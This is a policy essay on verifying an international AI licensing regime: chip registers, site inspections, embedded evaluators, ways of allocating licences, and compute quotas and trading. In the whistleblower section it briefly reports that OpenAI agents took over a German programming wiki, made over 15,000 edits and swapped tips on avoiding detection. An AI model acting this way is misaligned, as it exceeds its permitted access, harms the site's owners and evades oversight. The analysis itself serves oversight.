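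### Finding the computing sites

Inspectors could most easily start with the supply of chips, since so few companies make them. A chip register would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip. If chipmakers' sales records showed that 400,000 chips had gone to Sorland and its declared sites held 380,000, Sorland would have to account for the other 20,000. Inspectors could also ask to see chips chosen at random by serial number. This is ordinary bookkeeping, much like the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. The register would work less well for smuggled chips and for chips sold before it began, and if Sorland made its own chips, inspectors would need access to the factories.

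Satellite images and electricity records provide a separate check. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 homes. It needs its own substation and a lot of cooling equipment, both visible in commercial satellite photographs. But photographs cannot show whether a building is used to train AI or stream films, and a site with 1,000 chips draws no more power than many ordinary factories. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks, and limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

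Whistleblowers may also reveal secret sites. Wasil recounts that the IAEA sent inspectors after Iranian whistleblowers revealed their country's hidden nuclear programme. Norland's intelligence agencies could look for sites without Sorland's permission, but they may not want to reveal how they found one, and other members would then have to take Norland's word for it.

### Checking what a declared site does

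On a site visit, inspectors can count the chips, check their serial numbers, see how they are connected and read the power meters. These visits could start as soon as a treaty allowed them. Inspectors would learn how much computing the site could do, but very little about what it had computed.

Inspectors need records of computing jobs to do that. Cedar would log the code, data and chips used for each large job, and save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would then choose some of the stretches between saved copies and run them again on a computer that both states trusted. If Cedar's record of a training run had 1,000 stretches and 50 were false, inspectors who re-ran 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false stretch. Re-running 60 stretches of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a month's work for 6,000 chips at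 the speeds in the earlier example. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared jobs accounted for all the computing the site could have done, perhaps with sensors that measured its power use.

Partial re-running is not ready for use between rivals. AI chips can give slightly different results each time they run the same job, so inspectors would need to know how large a difference could arise without cheating. Researchers also have to show that the method would catch a determined cheat.

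The chips themselves could instead keep a digitally signed record of any training run above a threshold and check in with the licensing authority at regular intervals, as Gomes proposes. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some capabilities but would not shut down at once. At sites with no internet connection, someone could deliver the renewed permission by hand. This method could give inspectors the most precise evidence, but it is among the least mature. Some chips already have relevant security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat them. They also describe devices that would read the data passing between chips. They think these could be added to existing equipment, but in 2025 much of that technology still had to be built or properly tested.

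If a regulator can restrict chips remotely, a government might be tempted to use that power to hurt a competitor. Gomes would therefore require several parties to approve any remote restriction.

### How many sites to visit

If inspectors cannot visit every site, they can choose some at random. Let N be the number of declared sites, k the number in breach and n the number of visits. C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The probability of finding at least one breach is:

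P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

With 100 sites, 5 of them in breach, and 20 visits:

P = 1 − C(95, 20) / C(100, 20) = 0.68

If five of 100 sites are in breach and inspectors visit 20 at random, the chance that they miss all five is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or 0.32. The probability of finding a breach is therefore 0.68, and it rises to 0.95 with 45 visits.

The formula assumes that a visit to an offending site always reveals the breach. If visits revealed it only half the time, the probabilities would fall to 0.41 for 20 visits and 0.72 for 45. The formula also assumes that owners have declared every site. Inspectors who choose from the declared list will never visit a secret site.

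Random visits are also a poor way to find a single offender. If one of the 100 sites were in breach, inspectors would have a 20% chance of finding it with 20 visits and would need 95 visits for a 95% chance. One very large site can be enough to train a frontier model, so it would be sensible to visit every site of that size and sample only the smaller ones.

### Checking the developer's safety work

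Methods for the third question are the least developed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats international approval of a safety case as the ideal basis for an agreement, but mostly uses training compute as a stand-in because the science of AI safety is too immature. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the problem of checking that developers run the required model tests to future work.

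Testing a finished model is not enough. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing company Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on whether the developer monitors every internal use of a model and how it responds to alarms. To judge this at Cedar, inspectors would need to read training records, monitoring logs and incident reports, and talk to the staff who wrote them.

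Interviews are simple to arrange. Inspectors can ask three engineers separately about the same incident and compare their answers with the logs. Baker and colleagues think these could help with all three questions, but how much interviews reveal depends on how well people lie. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could easily abuse them.

Whistleblower programmes are also ready to use. A treaty could forbid reprisals and give staff a confidential way to contact inspectors. Employees of American companies have spoken out without such a treaty. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). An engineer on a state project in Sorland could go to prison for saying much less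 to a foreigner. The UN Security Council faced a similar problem in 2002, and authorised weapons inspectors to interview Iraqis outside Iraq and help their families leave.

Companies don't always volunteer bad news. Nolan reports that OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and swapped tips there on avoiding detection. Outside researchers discovered the episode later. An assessor already working inside the company might have heard about it sooner.

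### What embedded evaluators have been allowed to do

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They would assess its models and training, verify that the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. According to Nolan, the access would be permanent and equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and the evaluators would have the right to publish without the company's editorial control.

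Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. It was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

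In November, METR published the results of its first long stay at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, was there from 12 August, a month before Amodei's promise, to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

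METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning, although METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

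Even so, the evaluators learned much more than they could have from outside. In the spring, METR (2026) had reviewed an Anthropic risk report mainly from documents the company supplied. It found that the report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. By November it had seen enough to disagree with the company on a specific point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a licence imposed extra duties at such a threshold, the company should not be the only one to decide whether it had been crossed.

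OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. One of the four assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

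Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A licence could help most with the last problem, because evaluators could report to a regulator with the power to refuse the next training run. It could also let the regulator read the evidence that the public version leaves out. That would probably satisfy Norland about Alder, but Sorland would still have to trust evaluators and a regulator from Norland, and would object if it got only the edited version.

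### Protecting secrets during an inspection

To prove to Sorland what its data centre has computed, Alder would have to declare its model weights, training data and code, which are what a rival most wants. An inspector who copied the weights would need nothing else, and one who understood a new training method could remember it without copying anything. The location of a data centre is much less sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A treaty could therefore begin with declarations of sites while negotiators worked on the harder questions.

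Under managed access, the inspected party may limit what inspectors see as long as it finds another way to answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment, put papers away, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. At Alder, an inspector could read incident reports in a room without phones or network connections, and watch Alder's engineers search the monitoring logs at her request. She could learn whether an alarm had gone unanswered for a week without seeing the training code.

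Neutral inspectors would reduce the risk further. An agency could hire them from states with no frontier developer and bar them from working for any such developer for several years afterwards. Sorland might accept an inspector from Westmark even though it would refuse one from Norland. But these limits would shrink an already small pool of qualified people. Spies can also recruit neutral inspectors, so neutrality is best combined with managed access.

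Some checks could reveal only a yes or a no. In the late 1990s American, Russian and IAEA engineers designed devices that could measure a sealed container of plutonium and show a green or a red light, without displaying the measurements. The two countries never put the devices into service. Both sides have to trust such a device, because the owner fears that it will leak secrets and the inspector fears that it will show green whatever the container holds.

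For AI, Alder would load its model into a protected computer, Norland's and Sorland's inspectors would load their tests, and only "pass" or "fail" would come out. Each result would reveal at most one bit of information, so a thousand tests would reveal at most 1,000 bits. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits. Alder would not see the tests, so it could not train its model to pass them. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AISI has tried this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. The hardware would have to become much harder to break into before rival states could depend on it.

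A yes-or-no check works well for a question such as whether a run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, but not for a safety case, where people have to read the evidence and argue about what it means. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to put it together.

### Who could demand an inspection

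A routine inspection takes place on a schedule or at random and does not require suspicion of a violation. The licence would require Alder to accept these inspections by the licensing authority, so Alder would break its licence by refusing one. Under Gomes's proposal, most routine checking would consist of automatic reports from chips, with scheduled reviews in addition.

The authority would order a special inspection when it had a specific reason to look further. Gomes lists four triggers:

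- computing patterns that do not match the declared work
- a credible report from a third party that someone is using a model in breach of the rules
- a missed report
- a training run above an agreed amount of compute

The first three are grounds for concern. The last would apply to every frontier run, however well the developer behaved, so a licensing regime should cover it in routine inspections. Refusing a special inspection should also count as a breach, because otherwise the developers with the most to hide would refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest making refusal a procedural violation, separate from any violation the inspectors were looking for. The IAEA's board similarly found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement after it refused a special inspection in 1993. Honest mistakes will also trigger inspections, so the authority could first ask for an explanation and send a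 team only if the answer was inadequate.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but it may use managed access and can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. The executive council of the organisation that enforces the convention can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and can later make the requesting state pay. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Wasil points out that the organisation did not officially investigate Russia even after the United States concluded in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

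An AI treaty would need this power most for suspected secret sites, which have no licence and so no duty to admit anybody. With no licence holder to hold responsible, a refusal would have to count as a breach by Sorland itself. The 108 hours would also be too long. Traces of a chemical can stay on a factory floor for weeks, but computer records may not last, and 100,000 chips can do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 108 hours. A treaty could require the site to stop computing and preserve its records as soon as the demand arrived. Sorland might then challenge Alder's main data centre in the week of a launch just to interrupt the launch, so each state would probably be allowed to make only a few such demands a year.

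## Dividing licences among states and companies

Every licence holder needs inspectors, and few people are qualified. METR put six researchers into Anthropic, and Apollo Research agreed to put six into OpenAI. At that rate, six licence holders would need 36 embedded evaluators and twenty would need 120. A treaty could therefore fix the number of licences in advance, even if more developers met the safety standard.

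### Open or limited licensing

A limit could also reduce a risk that the standard does not cover. The standard applies to one developer at a time, but the chance that some model escapes or falls into a thief's hands grows with the number of developers. Suppose each developer that meets the standard still has a 2 percent chance of such a failure every year, independently of the others. With n developers, the chance of at least one failure in a year is:

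P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each developer's risk is 2 percent, the total risk is 11 percent for six developers, 13 percent for seven and 22 percent for twelve. A stricter standard can also lower the total risk. If it halved each developer's risk to 1 percent, the authority could license twelve developers and face the same total risk as with six. A limit on the number of licences is most useful when nobody knows how to make the standard stricter, which may well be true of AI at present.

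Limiting the number of licences makes each one more valuable. New York has long limited the number of its taxis, and by 2014 the right to run one sold for more than $1 million. Owners who had paid that much had a strong reason to oppose new permits, and the holders of six AI licences would have far more money at stake. Under open licensing, the authority can give a developer it rejects a list of faults to fix, but under a limit it may reject a developer with no faults because all the licences are taken. That developer's government may then let it carry on without a licence.

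Open licensing might not produce many more than six holders. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which no university or start-up could raise. If cheaper methods let fifty companies reach the frontier, the number of licences would matter much more, but a limit would also be much harder to enforce. The authority could sensibly start with open licensing and a queue, licensing every applicant who qualifies as fast as it can find inspectors for them.

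### Seven applicants for six licences

Suppose the negotiators settle on six licences, and seven developers meet the standard. Three are American, two are Chinese, one is European, and a coalition of poorer states set up the seventh. The American developers are furthest ahead, followed by the Chinese, the European and the coalition's.

| Rule | US | China | Europe | Coalition | Most likely to refuse to sign |
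|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Coalition |
| Equal shares for states | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | US |
| Auction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Coalition |
| Lottery (average result) | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | US or China |
| Safety contest, if an American developer has the worst record | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | US |
| One place reserved for latecomers, the rest by current position | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Europe |

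Allocation by current position gives licences to whoever is furthest ahead on a chosen date. Busy airports do something similar when they let an airline keep a landing slot that it used at least 80 percent of the time in the previous season. The United States and China would find this rule the easiest to accept, because neither would have to close a working company. The date should be in the past, because every developer would rush to get ahead before a future one. The coalition would gain nothing by signing under this rule, and its members could offer land and electricity to developers that wanted to avoid the rules.

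Equal shares would give each of the four parties one licence. Only the United States and China would then have applicants left, so each would take one more. The United States would have to close a leading company while China kept both of its companies, although American AI supercomputing power is about five times China's. The parties would also argue over how to count states, since Europe could claim to count as 27 and the coalition might have forty members.

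Suppose six licences are auctioned, and the American developers bid $40 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion, the Chinese $25 billion and $15 billion, the European $5 billion and the coalition's $1 billion. If every winner pays the highest losing bid, each pays $1 billion and the auction raises $6 billion. The treaty could give all of this to the coalition, which would be six times its bid. But the coalition bid what it could afford, and having its own developer may be worth much more to it than that. Governments can also bid on their companies' behalf, so an auction between states may mainly favour the companies with the largest subsidies.

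Lobbying cannot influence the outcome of a lottery. But the loser would be an American developer in three draws out of seven and a Chinese developer in two out of seven, and a government whose best company lost would probably leave the treaty rather than shut the company down. Lotteries also attract extra entries. When the American telecoms regulator gave out mobile phone licences by lottery in the 1980s, speculators sent in hundreds of thousands of applications, and one group of winners sold its licence for Cape Cod for about $41 million. If American companies also entered nine subsidiaries, they would hold 12 of 16 tickets and could expect to win 4.5 licences on average. The safety standard would exclude shell companies, but a large company could split off a subsidiary able to meet it.

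Of these rules, only a contest on safety record gives developers a reason to exceed the required standard, but it is also the hardest to judge. Counting reported incidents would penalise the companies that look hardest for problems and admit to them. The coalition's developer has hardly any record, which the judges could treat as either a clean record or a lack of evidence. It would be fairer to score audited safety practices and to penalise hidden incidents much more heavily than reported ones.

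Reserving a place guarantees a licence to a newcomer that would probably lose if licences were allocated by current position or by auction. Britain reserved one of the five mobile phone licences it auctioned in 2000 for a company new to the market, and still raised £22.5 billion. In the AI case, Europe would lose its only developer. The coalition's developer would also need enough chips and engineers to use its licence.

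Each rule shuts out only one qualified developer, so issuing a seventh licence would avoid the exclusion. In the earlier example, that raises the yearly risk from 11 to 13 percent, which may do less harm than losing the United States, Europe or the coalition from the treaty. However, an eighth applicant could then use the same argument to ask for another licence.

### How the International Seabed Authority allots contracts

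Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind. The convention requires anyone who explores or mines it to hold a contract from the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica. The Authority's annual report (International Seabed Authority, 2026) counted 172 members and 31 exploration contracts in force at the end of March. A campaign group's press release, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), gave the same number of contracts in July. Three Chinese bodies hold five of the contracts, more than bodies from any other country, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026).

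A state can apply for itself, but a company needs a sponsoring state. The applicant proposes a plan of work for a block of seabed, a commission of experts reviews the plan, and a council of 36 members decides. The contractor then has the sole right to explore that block for 15 years, and can request five-year extensions. It reports every year and goes through a fuller review every five years. The Authority sets no limit on the number of contracts, so this is closer to open licensing, although early applicants choose their blocks first.

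The "parallel system" reserves part of the seabed for countries that start mining later. A developed state that wants to explore for nodules (metal-rich lumps on the ocean floor) must propose an area valuable enough for two mining operations. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Current status of reserved areas with ISA* (2024), the state divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and hands over its survey data. The Authority then chooses which part to reserve, so the state has good reason to divide the area fairly.

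Developing countries can apply to explore the reserved part, as can the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority is meant to run for all its members. The Enterprise has first refusal, according to *Comments on the draft exploitation regulations* (2025), which criticised the draft mining rules for not yet covering reserved areas. For two other kinds of deposit, where it is hard to survey two equal sites, applicants may offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead of a reserved area.

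Seven of the 31 contracts cover reserved areas. Their sponsors are Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, Jamaica and China. The system has brought in several very small states, but often with backing from a foreign company. The contractors for Nauru and Tonga are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Kiribati's contractor ended its services agreement with an outside engineering firm in 2025 and asked to suspend its obligations until it found a new partner. The Enterprise still does not operate independently.

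A licence reserved for poorer states could end up with a company from a richer one. An American company that missed out on an ordinary licence could open a subsidiary in a coalition country and apply for the reserved place. To prevent this, the treaty would have to base eligibility on who actually controls the developer. It would also need to define latecomer states by what their developers can do, since a general list of developing countries might include China.

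Sharing the seabed is easier than sharing AI. Contractors can explore separate blocks for years without interfering with one another, and the Authority has not yet had to license commercial mining. It has been working on the rules since 2014, and in July 2026 its council postponed the talks until March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules* reports that members still disagree about how to share the proceeds and that 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause. For now, developing countries benefit mostly through training. Contractors offered them and the Authority's staff 70 new training places in the year to March 2026.

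At the same July meeting, the council gave Nauru's contractor another five years. The Authority was still investigating whether the company had broken its obligations, because a sister company had applied to the United States for permits in the same areas. Mongabay reports that the contractor had met all the criteria for renewal. It and Tonga's contractor had sued the Authority over the investigation. Their suit was the first contentious case to reach the tribunal's seabed chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The judges let the investigation continue as long as the contractors got a fair hearing, and have yet to decide the main dispute. An AI treaty should make the conduct of sister companies one of the criteria for renewal from the start.

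### What a sponsoring state owes

The same chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) set out the duties of sponsoring states in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). A sponsor must do its utmost to make the contractor obey the rules, but does not have to guarantee that it will. The sponsor must pass suitable laws and enforce them, and take more care when the activity is riskier. It also has direct duties, such as helping the Authority to supervise, taking precautions before the science is certain, and giving victims a way to claim compensation. Most of these duties are the same for rich and poor states, because the judges feared that companies would otherwise look for sponsors "of convenience" with lighter rules.

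According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011), a sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage, and the causal link cannot be presumed. A state that took all the necessary measures to make its contractor comply does not have to cover what the contractor cannot pay. The judges suggested that a trust fund could cover the unpaid damage.

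Suppose a Chinese licence holder's model escapes and does $50 billion of damage, and the company can pay only $10 billion. Under the seabed rules, China would owe nothing if it had supervised the company properly, and the victims would be $40 billion short. Space law is stricter, because a 1972 convention makes a state that launches a satellite pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if the state was not careless. A similar rule for AI would give China a stronger reason to supervise its developers closely, but a coalition of poor states responsible for a developer could not pay the $40 billion either. An AI treaty would probably also need compulsory insurance or a common fund.

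### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave a privileged status to states that already had nuclear weapons. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The other members agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they received promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and good-faith negotiations on disarmament.

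Many governments came to resent this. India never joined, and Indian officials called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Israel and Pakistan also stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five have not disarmed and that exporters hold back technology the treaty promised. In 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

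Defenders of the older treaty reply that the bargain has largely held. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty. The world's warheads have fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The treaty was only partly responsible, since American protection gave countries such as Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and most of the warhead cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow. Even so, the great majority of members have kept their promise for more than fifty years under openly unequal terms.

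Giving AI licences to the current leaders would probably cause more resentment than limiting nuclear weapons to a few states did. Most governments had little use for nuclear weapons and were safer if their neighbours had none either, whereas almost every government wants advanced AI for its economy. The slow progress on nuclear disarmament should also make poorer states wary of promises about the future. They could ask instead for licences that expire after five years and return to a common pool. Belfield's proposed chip treaty is fairer in this respect, because a state could qualify for advanced chips at any time by regulating its developers properly.

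### Owning shares instead of holding a licence

A state without a licence could instead own part of a company that has one. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas. Investors worldwide could buy shares in these companies. Shareholders, including governments, pension funds and private citizens, would have votes and receive part of the profits. The state where a company is based would regulate it and promise not to seize it.

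In the single-company version, governments could subsidise the company and hold back its competitors. The version with several companies drops those measures, so it is much like the present situation but with wider ownership. Bostrom does not say which version is better. He notes that if one of several companies refuses to build a harmful product, another may build it, which is a reason to keep the number of companies very small.

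One objection is that shareholders may get money without much control. Bostrom illustrates the model with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and suggests that the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties. If 900 of every 1,000 shares carried one vote, 90 carried ten and 10 carried a thousand, the holders of one-vote shares would receive 90 percent of the profits but have less than 8 percent of the votes, while the holders of 1,000-vote shares would have about 85 percent. The host government could also forbid the company to sell its best models abroad, whatever the foreign shareholders wanted. Bostrom accepts that China might continue its own projects for this reason even if it owned a good part of the American companies. He thinks shares might make rivals hurry slightly less, and would at least give them more than a purely American project would.

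Poor countries would also struggle to afford a stake. If each of six licence holders were worth $1 trillion, 1 percent of all six would cost $60 billion. Bostrom replies that open investment should be compared with realistic alternatives. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone owns the same amount to 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, so open investment would be slightly more equal.

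It looks worse when compared with a licensing system that has developers in several countries. Suppose the United States held three licences of equal value, China two and the EU one, and each shared its gains equally among its own citizens. The same calculation then gives about 0.83. Equal sharing is a generous assumption about governments, but Bostrom makes the same assumption about the American project.

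A treaty could combine the two ideas by making licence holders pay in shares. If each of the six gave 2 percent of its stock to a fund for states without a licence, the fund would own $120 billion of shares, and the coalition would not have to raise the money. But the fund would have little say in how the companies were run unless the treaty also required them to hand over shares with extra votes.

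## Compute quotas and trade in them

A compute quota limits the total compute that one licence holder may use in a period, such as a year. A licence can be granted without one. A threshold applies to each training run separately. Under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Alder could do fifty runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year without asking anybody. A quota of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year would stop it during the sixth run. But with a quota and no threshold, Alder could use the whole amount on one run that nobody had examined, so drafters who want quotas still need a threshold.

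Quotas appeal to people who want to slow progress at the frontier and keep several developers near it. Cedar's managers would fear Alder less if they knew it could not simply outspend them.

### The parts of a quota scheme

States first have to agree on a total. Suppose they settle on 10 units a year for all frontier training, where one unit is 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. At the chip speeds in the earlier examples, that site could do about 19 units a year, so the world's quota would use about half of its capacity. The right total depends on how much progress governments think they can cope with. No formula gives that amount, and two rivals will probably disagree about it.

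*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China put all their AI companies under a common compute ceiling. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for detailing how to make compute visible to both governments but including almost nothing on how they would decide what it may be used for. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. A treaty with quotas would need a voting rule for setting the total, or its members would end up settling it the same way.

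Quotas could be measured in FLOP, chip-hours or electricity. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft text, defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, which are stored with 32 binary digits. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process much faster, so a treaty with that definition would need conversion rates. Chip-hours are easier to meter, and one unit is about 690 million hours on an H100. Electricity is the easiest to check from outside. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, one unit takes about 970 gigawatt-hours. But if the next generation of chips did twice as much work per hour and per kilowatt-hour, a quota in chip-hours or electricity would allow twice as many FLOP. The safest choice is probably to set the quota in FLOP and use electricity meters as a check.

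A year is a sensible period for a quota, since a large training run takes months. Letting companies save unused quota for later years is riskier than it is in carbon markets. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much harm next year as this year, but a unit of compute becomes more useful as training methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, a unit that Alder saves for two years will achieve as much as nine units used today. Alder could also save its quota for three years and then train a far larger model than Cedar could. Unused quota should therefore expire, or at least shrink.

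The simplest rule for the first allocation multiplies each company's past use by a common factor below one. Under this rule, the shares of world AI compute in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) would split the 10 units into 7.5 for the United States, 1.5 for China, 0.5 for the EU and 0.5 for everyone else. China would be unlikely to accept that split. Quotas are still easier to negotiate than licences, because negotiators can move half a unit from one side to the other but can't usefully divide a licence.

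The expected penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating. If an extra unit were worth $15 billion to Alder and inspectors noticed overuse half the time, only a fine of more than $30 billion would deter it. Alder would still have the model after paying the fine, so the regulator would also have to forbid Alder to use it. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that would prevent overuse by switching off after a licensed amount of training or inference (running a finished model). Rivals could not yet rely on this or other security features on chips.

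### Existing proposals

Very few people have proposed a market in AI compute. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) comes closest to what a licensing regime would need. In its proposal, a regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards, and a developer with a better rating would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the cap, and revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in poorer countries.

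Suppose a careful developer needs 0.8 permits per unit of compute and a careless one needs 1.5. With five permits each, the first can use 6.25 units and the second 3.3. This gives companies a financial reason to improve their safeguards, which a plain quota doesn't. But the cap on permits no longer fixes total compute. If every developer earned the 0.8 rating, ten permits would cover 12.5 units. Every developer would also press its evaluator for that rating. Christoph accepts that using compute is not itself harmful and that companies may split up their runs to stay below the threshold.

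Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a market for the compute that companies use to serve customers. They leave out training because they think capping it would be harsh and unrealistic. They want to save energy and help small companies, which could sell allowances they did not need. Each company would get free allowances in proportion to its existing computing multiplied by a benchmark for electricity per FLOP. A company that does more computing would therefore get more allowances later, so the scheme would discourage waste without limiting the amount of AI.

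In their model, a company uses less compute when it has to pay for permits. In the simplest version, a permit price equal to the running cost of the compute cuts use by 29 percent. But they assume that no company can influence the permit price, which is hard to believe of a market with six licence holders.

Other proposals have quotas without trade. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by the group that wrote Plan A, suggests requiring each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. The company could keep its data centres busy and earn money from them, which would make the rule easier to accept. However, a company that doubled its chips would also double the compute it could use to make models more capable. Auditors would have to make sure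 that work for customers did not produce training data for the next model, so the group would forbid companies to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data.

Plan A includes trade only as a fallback, for consumer chips. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan, governments might set up a cap-and-trade system for those chips if production were on course to double, because enough linked laptops and phones could then train a frontier model.

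A US export rule of January 2025 set country quotas for advanced chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, eighteen countries could buy the chips freely, China and others under arms embargoes faced an effective ban, and all other countries could buy only up to various caps. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

### Ten units and two developers

Suppose Alder and Cedar are the only licence holders and each starts with 5 of the 10 units. Alder has more customers, so it gains more from extra compute. It values its next unit at $20 billion minus $1 billion for every unit it already holds. Cedar values its next unit at $12 billion minus $1 billion for every unit it already holds. The table gives the values in billions of dollars as Cedar sells its units one by one.

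| Unit sold | Worth to Alder | Worth to Cedar | Gain from the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Second | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Fourth | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Fifth | 11 | 12 | No sale |

Trade stops after four sales, when Alder has 9 units and Cedar has 1. Together the two companies are $16 billion better off than when they started, and the split is efficient in the economic sense that no other division of the 10 units would be worth more to them. But Alder now has 90 percent of the world's frontier training, a concentration that licensing several developers was supposed to prevent.

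The treaty could limit how much compute any developer may hold. With a limit of 6 units, only the first sale can go ahead. Cedar keeps 4 units, and the gain from trade falls from $16 billion to $7 billion, so keeping a strong second developer costs $9 billion.

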